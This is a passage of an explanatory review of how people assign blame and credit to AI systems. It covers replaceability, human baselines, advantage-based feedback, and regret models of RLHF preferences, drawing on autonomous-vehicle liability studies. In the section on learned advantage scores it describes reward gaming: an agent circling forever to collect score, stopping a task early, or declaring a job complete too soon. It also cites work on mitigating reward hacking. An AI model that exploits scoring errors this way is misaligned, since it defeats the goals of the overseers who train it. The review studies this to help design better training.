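where α is a starting level and the two w terms are weights. Pivotality measures how close the agent's choice came to deciding the outcome. It is 1 if the other choice would have changed the result, and ½ if one more thing would have had to be different.

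The researchers tested this by giving 41 people stories about a gardener who has two fertilisers, one with a 70% chance of making a flower grow and one with a 30% chance. Participants learned which fertiliser the gardener used, whether the flower grew and what the other fertiliser would have done. They held the gardener more responsible if the other fertiliser would have changed the result. When Gerstenberg and colleagues fitted the formula to all their experiments, its two ingredients had equal weights.

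Pivotality compares two things the same gardener could have done, so it is an action-centred contrast. Even the strongest evidence for the replacement model therefore suggests that people use both kinds of comparison. An overseer of the database agent might ask what the choice of method reveals about the agent, and whether the other method would have kept customers online.

### How easily someone else could have done it

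The replacement model concerns what an action reveals about an agent. Wu and Gerstenberg studied a more literal kind of replacement, which is whether someone else would have done the job if the agent had not been available. They illustrate the idea with the film *Ocean's 8*, in which a gang recruits a brilliant hacker and a pickpocket for a robbery. The robbery needs both of them, but pickpockets are easy to find, so the hacker seems more responsible for its success.

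In their experiments, a village builds ships, and each ship needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. If the carpenter who helped had said no, the village would have asked the other carpenters one at a time. The chance that at least one would have agreed is

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the chance that a particular carpenter says yes. If each would agree half the time, one spare carpenter makes a replacement 50% likely, two make it 75% likely and three 87.5%. Each extra carpenter matters less than the one before.

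Fifty participants rated the responsibility of craftspeople who had all contributed equally. Ratings fell as the number of possible replacements rose, and the first replacement made the biggest difference. The fitted replaceability model gives a rating of about 88 out of 100 to a craftsperson nobody could replace, and about 60 to one whom somebody would certainly have replaced. This model described 32 of the 50 better than a model in which equal contributions earn equal responsibility. The other 18 seem to have judged people by what they contributed. One participant who did so wrote that the ship needs all three professions, however many people were available.

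This first experiment could not show that people imagine replacements, because they might instead have spread responsibility over a larger group. Wu and Gerstenberg therefore varied how busy the spare craftspeople were and how likely the original one was to need replacing. They report that across all three experiments, their model explained the ratings better than models that used only what actually happened.

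Another 50 participants judged gears in a machine instead of people. Each machine needed a blue, a green and a yellow gear, and the village had some spares. Ratings followed the same pattern and fell further, from about 86 for a gear with no substitute to about 44 for one certain to have a working substitute. People can evidently think in terms of replacement without believing that the thing they are judging has a mind, which removes one objection to applying the idea to AI.

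But the participants replaced gears with other gears and carpenters with other carpenters, and none had to imagine a person in place of a machine. If overseers also swap like for like, they will compare the database agent with another company's agent rather than with the engineer. The experiments also covered only successes, while most inquiries into AI systems begin with a failure.

Being replaceable can also be an excuse. Wu and Gerstenberg describe an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which people could take money in exchange for the death of a mouse. More people accepted when the decision was part of a market trade than when they decided alone, perhaps because traders can think that somebody else will do it anyway. People also hold someone who makes a decision more responsible than someone who carries it out, possibly because the person carrying it out is easier to replace. An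 AI agent that follows instructions is very easy to replace, so on this reasoning an overseer should hold it less responsible for a bad job and hold whoever ordered the work more responsible.

### Crashes that the car did not cause

The closest evidence on AI comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who studied crashes in which a self-driving car was not at fault. People compared the car with an imagined human driver who would have avoided the crash, and they held the car's maker liable.

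The person overseers imagine in these judgments seems to be unusually alert, and may do things that most real drivers couldn't. When someone runs a red light and hits a human driver's car, few people ask whether a better driver would have got out of the way. An overseer who says "a person would have swerved" may mean "it was possible to swerve", and so be comparing the AI's action with the best available one.

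A verdict alone doesn't show which comparison an overseer made. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, argue that a maker may be held liable for a crash its car did not cause because the car could have avoided more than a human driver could. A juror persuaded by this would find the maker liable because the car should have done better than a person. A juror who imagined a human swerving would reach the same verdict because the car did worse than a person.

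An experiment can separate the two by controlling whether the crash was avoidable. If nobody could have avoided it, neither an ideal car nor an ideal driver would have done better, and any remaining blame must have another source. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025), a registered plan for an experiment with mock judges, varies whether the driver is human or autonomous and whether the accident was preventable. Adding a condition in which a machine could have prevented the crash but a person couldn't would test more directly whether judges compare the car with a human driver.

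### A person who could have taken over

Sometimes a person was using the machine when the AI acted, so the overseer doesn't have to imagine one in the AI's place. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) studied machines with a manual mode, which lets the user take back control. People wanted a manual mode even when the AI was more efficient and the option cost extra. But when the AI made a mistake, observers blamed the human more if a manual mode existed, even if the human had no time to use it or was unable to.

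A formula that Wu and Gerstenberg take from earlier work by John Petrocelli and colleagues helps to explain why this is odd. It says that an "if only" thought should affect responsibility in proportion to two probabilities multiplied together:

strength of the thought = p(it could have happened) × p(it would have changed the outcome)

Without a manual mode, "if only the driver had taken over" has a first probability of zero. With a manual mode but only half a second to react, that probability is still close to zero, so blame should hardly change. But blame does rise, which suggests that people respond to whether the alternative exists and pay too little attention to whether anyone could have used it. In their last study, Arnestad and colleagues examined two possible reasons for the extra blame: that observers see the human as more of a cause, and that they think more about what the human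 might have done.

Other studies of cars suggest that the effect is real but depends on the situation. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a study of 250 people, found that participants blamed drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Some participants cited the instruction in the car's manual to stay alert. Most had little experience of such cars (137 had never driven one and 64 rarely did), so they may have overestimated how easy it is to take over.

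In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but if both had, they blamed the human more. The study had almost 5,000 participants, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, it made no difference whether the human was the main driver or the backup. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that people blame a semi-autonomous car's automated system and its manufacturer more than the driver. The findings may differ because participants were told different things about each side's mistakes, which affected blame in Awad's study.

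What the AI was doing also matters, and a person who is involved does not necessarily get all the blame or credit. *Intelligence brings responsibility* compared crashes in which a driver's AI assistant was switched on or off. With the assistant off, participants rated the driver 143 points more responsible than the assistant. With it on, the gap shrank to 68 points. When the assistant was on and there was no crash, they rated the two about equally responsible.

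A different explanation fits cases where the person has no controls. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, comparing the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, none of whom could steer. Participants still held the people in driverless cars more responsible for injuring a pedestrian than the ordinary taxi passenger. They did so because they expected those people to foresee what might happen, not because those people seemed to have more control. An overseer who thinks this way compares what happened with the passenger never getting into the car, rather than with the passenger taking the wheel.

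That blame is probably small in absolute terms. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants divided blame for a crash among everyone involved. For fully autonomous cars, they put little on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

This evidence shows that people readily think of what a human could have done instead, which supports the view that overseers compare the AI with a person. It is weaker evidence about how people judge the AI itself. Someone who says "the driver should have taken over" is judging the driver by comparing what the driver did with what the driver could have done. They may not think the car drove worse than a person would have.

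### What the overseer would have done

The easiest person to imagine in the AI's place is oneself. Wu and Gerstenberg list what one would have done oneself as a source of expectations about how someone should act, alongside knowledge of that person and the norms of the field, and credit the idea to 2020 work by Simpson and colleagues. A head of engineering will be disappointed with the agent if she would have moved the database at night, but should be pleased if she would have handled the move worse.

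In the goalkeeper experiment, participants played the game themselves for ten rounds before judging anyone. They nearly always followed the odds, picking the unlikely side about once in ten rounds as goalkeepers and about once in twenty as contestants. If people simply gave others less credit for choosing differently from them, an unlikely success should have earned less credit in both games. Instead, it earned contestants less credit and goalkeepers more. Participants were willing to reward a choice they would not have made themselves, as long as they could believe that the player knew better.

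People who review an algorithm's advice are in a harder position, because they usually have to judge it before anyone knows how things turned out. A doctor who reads a scan and then sees that the software disagrees can't yet tell whether it has found something the doctor missed or made a mistake. Timing makes a large difference in the simplified model. Before the kick, an observer who sees the goalkeeper commit to the unlikely corner should lower the expected rate of success from 0.86 to 0.71, because a skilled goalkeeper would rarely have reason to go that way and a foolish one often would. If the ball then goes there, the expected rate rises to 0.92. For a contestant who picks the unlikely colour, the expected rate falls from 0.70 to 0.33 before the spin.

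A reviewer can therefore accept that the AI may be skilled and still be right to distrust it when it disagrees with them, until the outcome is known. This follows from the model, but Gerstenberg and colleagues did not observe it, because they always showed participants the outcome. If it holds for real reviewers, an AI that is better than its overseer will get its lowest ratings on the cases where it is most useful, and those ratings will recover only if someone later checks what happened.

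Another problem with using one's own choice as the standard is that the AI's advice can influence that choice. A reviewer who sees the advice first may come to feel that it is what they would have said anyway, and the verdict will then be close to zero whatever the advice was. Forming an opinion before seeing the advice gives the reviewer a baseline that the AI could not have influenced.

### Which person

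"A person" can mean many different people, and which one the overseer chooses can matter as much as whether the baseline is a person at all. The example below uses the same migration, still worth 70, with invented values for four possible substitutes.

| Who takes the agent's place | Value of their work | Verdict on the 70 | What follows from choosing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average employee | 20 | +50 | The agent looks good at almost any specialised task |
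| A competent engineer | 60 | +10 | The verdict depends on what the profession regards as adequate |
| A leading specialist | 85 | −15 | The agent can do better than most engineers and still seem to fail |
| Another company's AI agent | 72 | −2 | The standard rises as AI improves, and a flaw that all agents share goes unnoticed |

The average person is a poor standard for tasks that most people can't do at all. Most adults can drive, so the average is more informative there, but it includes drivers who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. A self-driving car could beat that average while making mistakes that no sober driver would make. Comparing the AI with an expert avoids this problem, but overseers may then reject a system that does more good than the people it would actually replace. For example, if a clinic has no specialist, the realistic alternative to its software is a general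 doctor or a long wait.

Overseers may compare a self-driving car with what a competent engineering team would have built, rather than with a human driver. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of more than 900 trial judges, found that they assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances. If the judges had compared both cars with the same imagined driver, the two should have done equally well. The researchers write on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that a human driver's accident comes from ordinary inattention, while a self-driving car's comes from poor planning by a team of expert engineers, and that people "rightly expect more from technology firms" than from an average taxi driver. A judge who thinks this way expects the car to reflect months of preparation for that intersection, and makes no allowance for the second and a half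 a driver would have had to react.

Under this defence, overseers can put a driver, an engineer or a whole company in the AI's place, so a researcher can choose a human baseline to fit almost any verdict after the fact. To test the view, the researcher has to find out which person or company the overseer has in mind before seeing the verdict, much as the 2018 experiments measured beliefs about skill separately from credit.

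Gerstenberg and colleagues note that when Tom does something bad, an observer can ask "How do I expect Tom to act?" or "How do I expect a reasonable person to act?" Their participants saw each player act only once, so they had to rely on what players in general are like. An overseer who has worked with the same AI agent every day for a year knows a great deal about how that agent behaves, and may compare its action with its past behavior instead of with what an engineer would do.

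## The view that overseers compare the AI with its own usual conduct

People who train an agent seem to judge it partly by its record. The main evidence is a virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues. Participants recruited online had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green ones. They learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route.

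Each dog then made three trips. On the first two, it behaved as its label suggested, whatever feedback it got. On the third, every dog took the alright dog's detour, so the first step was identical for all of them. The researchers compared participants' ratings of that step. The scale ran from −50 to +50, with scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side, "Do Nothing" at zero, and praise and treats on the positive side.

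| What participants had seen before | What the detour meant | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad dog | Improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| An alright dog | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| A good dog | Decline | −10.8 | −18 |

A fixed baseline can't explain why the same step earned praise in one group and punishment in the others. The step was the same distance from the best route, from what a person would have done and from standing still, no matter what the dog had done earlier.

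But the own-conduct baseline doesn't fully explain the ratings either. Participants punished the alright dog for doing what it always did, although it should have scored about zero if they had compared it only with its past behaviour. Their ratings did not differ reliably from those of participants who had watched a good dog get worse. Perhaps people combine two baselines, and punish a step that falls short of the best route unless it improves on the dog's past behaviour. Or perhaps they compare the dog with what it should have learned by now. The alright dog took the detour again after participants had already had two chances to scold it for doing so.

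Participants also disagreed with one another. At least half of those with a bad dog gave the step +24 or more, but the mean was only +9.8, so the rest must have averaged below zero. Participants were both told how good their dog was and shown it walking, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the dog's reputation from the effect of its record.

### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback as advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the value of the action, and V is the value of the agent's usual behaviour, calculated as the average of Q over the possible actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one.

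An agent's policy is its usual behaviour, meaning the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Feedback is policy-dependent if the same action can earn a different score when the policy changes.

Suppose an agent has three possible actions, worth 1, 5 and 9. If it always takes the worst, V is 1 and the middle action earns 5 − 1 = +4. If it always takes the best, V is 9 and the middle action earns 5 − 9 = −4. Now suppose the agent takes the best action with probability p and the worst action the rest of the time. Then

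V = 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

and subtracting this from the value of each action gives its score.

| How often the agent takes the best action | V | Score for the worst action | Score for the middle action | Score for the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| 25% of the time | 3 | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| 50% of the time | 5 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| 75% of the time | 7 | −6 | −2 | +2 |
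| Always | 9 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

The best action earns 8(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent takes it, so praise fades as good behaviour becomes normal and disappears once it is certain. The middle action earns 4 − 8p, which is positive while the agent takes the best action less than half the time and negative once it does so more often. The same action is therefore praised at first and punished later. Animal trainers use both patterns deliberately, rewarding clumsy attempts at a trick only until the animal can do better.

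A more important consequence of the formula for oversight is that the agent's average score is zero at every stage. An agent that takes the best action 75% of the time scores +2 when it does and −6 when it doesn't, which averages to zero. An overseer who used only this baseline would therefore give an excellent agent and a terrible one the same average rating, so a company could not use the ratings to choose between them.

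This holds only if the overseer knows how the agent usually behaves. Suppose the agent has improved from taking the best action 25% of the time to 75%, but the overseer still expects 25%. The overseer will score it against 3 instead of 7, and its average rating will be +4. That average measures how far the agent exceeds the overseer's expectations, and it will fall back to zero as the overseer learns how the agent now behaves.

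*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), a review of ways to train agents from human signals, notes that people's feedback tends to be biased towards the positive. This is more positive than the formula predicts, so either trainers often underestimate their agents or they are not using the own-conduct baseline alone.

### Training an agent on such scores

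COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is the training algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) calculates whether each went better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. After each action, it changes the agent by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

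Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the agent's behaviour, and Δθ is the change to them. The person's score is f, and α sets the size of each change. π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps common actions from dominating just because the person scores them more often.

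Praise therefore makes an action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. A score of zero changes nothing, so the agent keeps a good habit when the trainer stops praising it.

TAMER, an older algorithm, instead learns to predict the score for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted score. This assumes that an action's score stays the same over time. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can fail with a small wheeled robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both together, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single, milder reward. The robot then moved forward, because the milder reward had lowered its predicted score for staying still below its predicted score for moving.

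They also compared the algorithms in a simulated grid, using three kinds of artificial feedback. When scores followed the advantage function, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs had not improved after 100 attempts. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the artificial trainer instead rewarded correct actions regardless of the agent's record, so an algorithm's performance depends on whether its designers guessed correctly what the scores mean.

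A trainer also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately praised the robot less as it improved, so the result is evidence that this technique works, but not that ordinary people use it.

COACH's success with ordinary trainers would not prove that they use the own-conduct baseline either. COACH makes the same average change to the agent whatever baseline the trainer subtracts, as long as the baseline is the same for every action in that situation. Because the probabilities of the actions must add up to one, the effects of adding the same amount to every score cancel out on average. A trainer who compared the agent with a competent engineer would therefore, on average, teach it the same thing as one who compared it with its own record.

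The baseline also matters when people can give only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to larger neural networks, each score is −1, 0 or 1. If the possible actions are worth 1, 5 and 9, a trainer who always compares them with a person whose work is worth 3 will give a thumbs up to both the 5 and the 9, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 9. A trainer who compares them with the agent's own usual work will start giving the 5 a thumbs down once that work is worth more than 5. This moving standard keeps the agent improving, but it makes average ratings uninformative.

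Developers may not need to know which kind of score they are getting. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered trainers who score an action's immediate reward, who mark it right or wrong, or who score its advantage. They showed that the original COACH can settle on poor behaviour with the first two kinds of trainer, because it gives distant rewards too much weight. Their corrected version learns from all three. However, the proof assumes that each trainer scores in only one way, and the dog experiment suggests that people may mix them.

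### Are trainers just getting tired?

Researchers had noticed before 2017 that people give agents less feedback as training goes on. The own-conduct baseline predicts this, but so does boredom.

Boredom is a poor explanation for the results of the dog experiment. All three groups had watched two trips before they rated the crucial step, so they should have been about equally bored. Bored participants would also probably have left the slider in the middle, where it started, but the groups moved it in opposite directions.

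Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How Humans Teach Agents*, tested the question more directly. Whenever a trainer's feedback became less frequent, the agent chose actions it rated as worse, and trainers responded with more feedback. People who had lost interest would have been less likely to respond, so at least some of the trainers' earlier silence probably meant that the agent was doing fine.

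### Are trainers judging or teaching?

A more serious objection is that trainers may be choosing whatever signal will help the agent learn, rather than rating how good its action was. Someone who praises a badly behaved dog for taking a detour may think the detour is poor but want the dog to know that it is improving.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues found good evidence that people use feedback in this way in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Their task was similar: a dog had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. In one experiment, 39 people each scored single steps by 24 different dogs. None of the dogs had a record, so participants had no usual conduct to compare a step with, yet they readily praised and punished. All but three participants gave scores that a dog could exploit by walking in circles, because the praise for returning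 to the path or following it outweighed any punishment for leaving it.

Scoring this way is a poor incentive but a reasonable way to show a learner which steps are right. In three further experiments, with 180 people each, participants trained software learners that responded to their scores. They succeeded with learners that treated praise as a message about which action was correct, but failed with learners built to collect as much praise as possible. Those learners often stayed on the path without ever going into the house, and participants did not reduce their praise to stop this.

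The same research also tested whether praise disappears once good behaviour is normal. Forty-one people trained a dog that improved for four days and then performed perfectly for seven. Praise for correct steps along the path fell steadily, but on the twelfth day it was still around 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, whereas the advantage function predicts zero. Participants had noticed the improvement, since their ratings of the dog's ability while it was learning closely tracked its true ability (an average correlation of 0.93).

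Neither account fits these results well. Praise fell, which it should not have done if it only meant "that was correct", but it did not vanish, as it should have if it only meant "that was better than usual". A trainer who gives some credit for being correct and some for improving would produce this partial decline. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) suggests instead that some trainers were trying to wean the dog off rewards, in which case reducing praise was itself a teaching method.

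Other findings suggest that people also make this comparison when they aren't teaching. According to a 2015 summary of the 2012 experiments by Knox, Glass and their co-authors, trainers gave much the same feedback whether they thought the agent could learn or was giving a fixed performance. People also expect others to judge them against their known ability. Ho and colleagues describe research by Wulf-Uwe Meyer in which learners who believed the teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, because praise for an easy task implies that the teacher expected less.

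The distinction matters because overseers have different jobs. A rater whose scores will train a model is partly a teacher, and may praise a weak answer to reinforce its improvement over the last one. Someone investigating a self-driving car's crash has no such aim. If overseers compare an AI with its own usual conduct mainly out of a teaching habit, they should do so often in training and rarely in investigations. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to reward a dog's step and also to write a report, which won't affect the dog's training, on how good the step was.

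### From dogs to language models

There is little evidence about newer systems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that change an agent's rewards during training, still relies on the 2017 dog experiment for the claim that trainers reward improvement over current competence. It presents the extension to other kinds of signal only as a possibility.

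Studies with simulated raters can't fill this gap if the simulation assumes a fixed standard. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) produced artificial ratings by dividing the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and giving each band a mark from 1 to 10. Behaviour that earns the same reward always gets the same mark, however good the agent has become. An algorithm that learns well from such ratings might do worse with people who get used to good work.

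The dog experiment would be easy to repeat with a coding agent. Three groups of engineers could each review ten pieces of the agent's work, with one group seeing weak work, another middling and the third strong. All three would then rate the same eleventh piece. Telling some of the engineers nothing about the agent's ability would help separate the effect of its record from the effect of its reputation. The drift in chatbot ratings that Chen and colleagues report fits the own-conduct account, but other causes are hard to rule out without comparison groups like these.

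Users of a language model may also find it harder to say what is usual. The dog had one task and a handful of squares, while a chatbot may write a poem, check a contract and explain a rash in one afternoon. A user who has seen it write fifty poems knows little about how well it normally checks contracts. In a blind comparison, where the models' names are hidden, raters may not know which model's record to consult. They then need another standard, and they can always use the best answer they can think of.

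## The view that overseers compare the AI with the best it could have done

People who say that an AI "should have" done something usually have a better action in mind. On this view, they compare what the AI did with the best thing it could have done and judge it by how far it fell short. They don't need to know the system's record or imagine a person in its place, so even someone using a chatbot for the first time can make the comparison. The score is never above zero, because nothing beats the best available action. The database agent scores −20, even though a competent engineer would have done the job worse.

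The most detailed version of this view comes from research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour.

### Adding up rewards or measuring regret

Developers who use RLHF have usually assumed that people comparing two short clips of behaviour add up the rewards in each and tend to prefer the one with the higher total, called the partial return. Knox and colleagues describe a case where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash is only scraped. Someone who only added up rewards would prefer the first clip, because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

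They propose that people choose the clip with less regret. When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

regret = V\*(start) − [rewards during the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is how well things can go from that point if the agent does everything right. (When luck is involved, the full formula removes its effect, so a good decision that turns out badly still has no regret.) In the table below, a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 50. These numbers are invented.

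| Clip | Value at the start | Rewards during the clip | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The second car starts at −1 because a scrape was the best anyone could have managed from there. It did as well as possible, while the first car needlessly gave up a safe position.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives a probability:

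P(prefer clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1))

This probability is 50% when the two regrets are equal, and it approaches 100% as clip 2 gets worse. The usual model has the same shape but uses the difference in total rewards. With the numbers above, the usual model gives a 73% chance that people prefer the car about to crash, whereas under the regret model they almost certainly prefer the car with the scrape.

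### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with people recruited online, who judged a van making deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each step cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, a coin added a dollar, and a roadblock took one away. Participants first drove the van themselves to learn the rules, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded anyone who scored poorly on a test of understanding or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

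The researchers scored each model by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people actually made. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, while the usual model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means the usual model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model predicted modestly better, but most of the variation in people's choices remained unexplained.

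The test was not designed to favour the regret model. The researchers made bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to work out, and they collected some of the data only to help the usual model learn. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in total rewards, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

This is good evidence that people do more than add up rewards, but weaker evidence that they compare the van with a perfect driver. Someone comparing it with an ordinary competent driver would also care whether the van ended up near its destination or next to a sheep. A better test would add a third model, in which the values at the start and end assume competent rather than perfect driving.

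*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a paper about getting people to choose in a particular way, points out that when two clips begin in the same place, the value at the start cancels out. The overseer's expectation cancelled out in the same way in the earlier comparison of two migrations. Two chatbot answers to the same question also share a starting point, so people's choices between them don't reveal whether they had an ideal answer in mind.

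Other researchers have nevertheless built on the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites it as a reason not to simulate people's choices between clips by adding up rewards. *SP3O* (2026) objects that evaluators can use regret only if they know or can estimate how much worse each action is than the best one. It proposes a model between summed rewards and regret that requires less of evaluators.

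### Why a developer might want people to choose by regret

Knox and colleagues also argue that regret would be a useful standard for people to follow. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is slightly better, averaging 0.5. People who judge only results will prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. But they would rank the three results the same way if a win were worth only 9, which would make the gamble worse than the safe option. If their choices are perfectly consistent, an algorithm can't learn from them whether to gamble.

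People who judge by regret give different answers in the two cases. If a win pays 11, they prefer the gamble even when it loses. If it pays 9, they prefer the safe option even when the gamble wins. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, an algorithm can always identify the best behaviour, assuming that people pick the better action at least half the time in any comparison. The advantage was smaller in practice. With plenty of real choices from the delivery game, the van learned to drive almost perfectly under both models, and regret helped mainly when there were few choices to learn from.

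If people do choose by regret, most developers have been misreading their choices. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that an algorithm which assumes such choices are based on reward learns a score for each action. The score should be zero for the best action and negative for every other. An agent that maximizes its total score will then always take the best action, because it can't do better than zero. It may also learn faster than usual, since each score shows immediately whether the action was right.

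Problems arise when the scores contain errors. Choices between clips of equal length show only how their total scores differ, so scores with an extra point added to every step fit the choices equally well. But the extra points can change what the agent does if it can affect how long the task lasts. If driving round the block earns a positive total, the van can earn more by circling forever than by making its delivery. If every possible loop loses points, an agent whose job is to keep going will look for a way to stop.

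In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treated the scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action. The agents' performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. Adding examples of what happens after a task ends, all with zero reward, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

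Chatbots have mostly avoided this problem because developers usually train them as if each answer were the whole task. A chatbot only needs to give the highest-scoring answer, and adding a point to every answer doesn't change which one that is. An agent that decides when a job is finished lacks this protection. The database agent, for example, might keep checking the same records or declare the move complete too early.

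### Blame and the options the agent had

Regret measures how much better an agent could have done overall. Blame is usually for a particular harm, and an agent may have had a better option that would not have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, therefore compare an action with each alternative by how likely the harm was under each. They also allow for how much the alternative would have cost the agent, in effort, time or danger:

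blame relative to an alternative = (reduction in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

The reduction counts as zero if the alternative would have made the harm more likely, and the extra cost counts as zero if the alternative would have cost less. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N makes cost matter less. An agent's blameworthiness is the highest figure across all the alternatives.

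Suppose the database agent copied the records in the afternoon, which had a 90% chance of cutting customers off. The table shows two alternatives, with invented numbers.

| Alternative | Chance of cutting customers off | Reduction | Extra cost | Blame if cost matters a lot (N = 10) | Blame if cost matters little (N = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records at night | 30% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
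| Run both servers side by side for a week | 5% | 0.85 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

An overseer who gives cost a lot of weight compares the agent's action with the night-time copy, which makes the agent's blameworthiness 0.54. Blameworthiness rises to 0.78 if the overseer gives cost little weight, because the comparison is then with the safer but more expensive method. Two overseers can therefore agree about every option and its risks but disagree about how much trouble the agent should have gone to.

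We rarely blame people for failing to be heroes because heroism requires so great a sacrifice. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The same reasoning may explain why people could fairly expect more from a machine than from a person. Watching every mirror without a break for ten hours would exhaust a driver but is easy for a self-driving car. If both miss the same cyclist, the car's failure is harder to excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't apply their definition to machines in this way, but doing so would lead to a stricter standard for machines without any prejudice against them.

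The definition does not always use the agent's own beliefs about the risks. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and thinks it is safe, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading them.

Praise needs a different baseline. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, it would be odd to praise Bob for not shooting him, even though he could have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy action with a default, which is usually doing nothing or doing what everyone expects. So an overseer could praise the database agent for moving the records, since they would not have been moved without it, and blame it for the outage, which it could have avoided. Using different baselines for praise and blame fits ordinary intuitions about the examples. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did not test whether people assign praise this way,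 though they said they hoped to.

### Stricter verdicts on identical conduct

If people compare machines with a nearly perfect alternative and humans with a more ordinary one, they should judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same conduct. Several experiments have found that people do judge machines more harshly. But people who dislike or fear machines would also do this, and some of the results fit that explanation better.

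Each of the 967 trial judges in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* took part in one of two experiments. In the first, a taxi hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and looking at her phone. A flash of light from a mirrored building had fooled the driver's eyes in one version and the car's sensors in the other. The judges read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates. On average, they put 52% of the fault on the taxi when it drove itself and 43% when a person drove it. The difference could have decided the case, because a plaintiff who is mostly at fault gets nothing. The pedestrian would have recovered some money under 67% of the judges' decisions in the self-driving case and 51% in the other.

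A higher standard could explain this result if the judges expected the car's engineers to have planned for glare. The second experiment is harder to explain that way, because the taxi company had already accepted full liability and the judges only had to decide how much to award for the victim's pain and suffering. For identical injuries, they awarded an average of $330,000 if the car drove itself and $256,000 if a person drove it. The median award was $100,000 in both cases, and the difference in averages came from the extremes. For example, 13% of judges awarded nothing in the human case, compared with 6% in the self-driving case.

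The victim's headaches would be no worse if the car had better options available. The researchers consider whether judges imagined a faster impact or used the award to punish the company, but conclude that bias is the most likely explanation.

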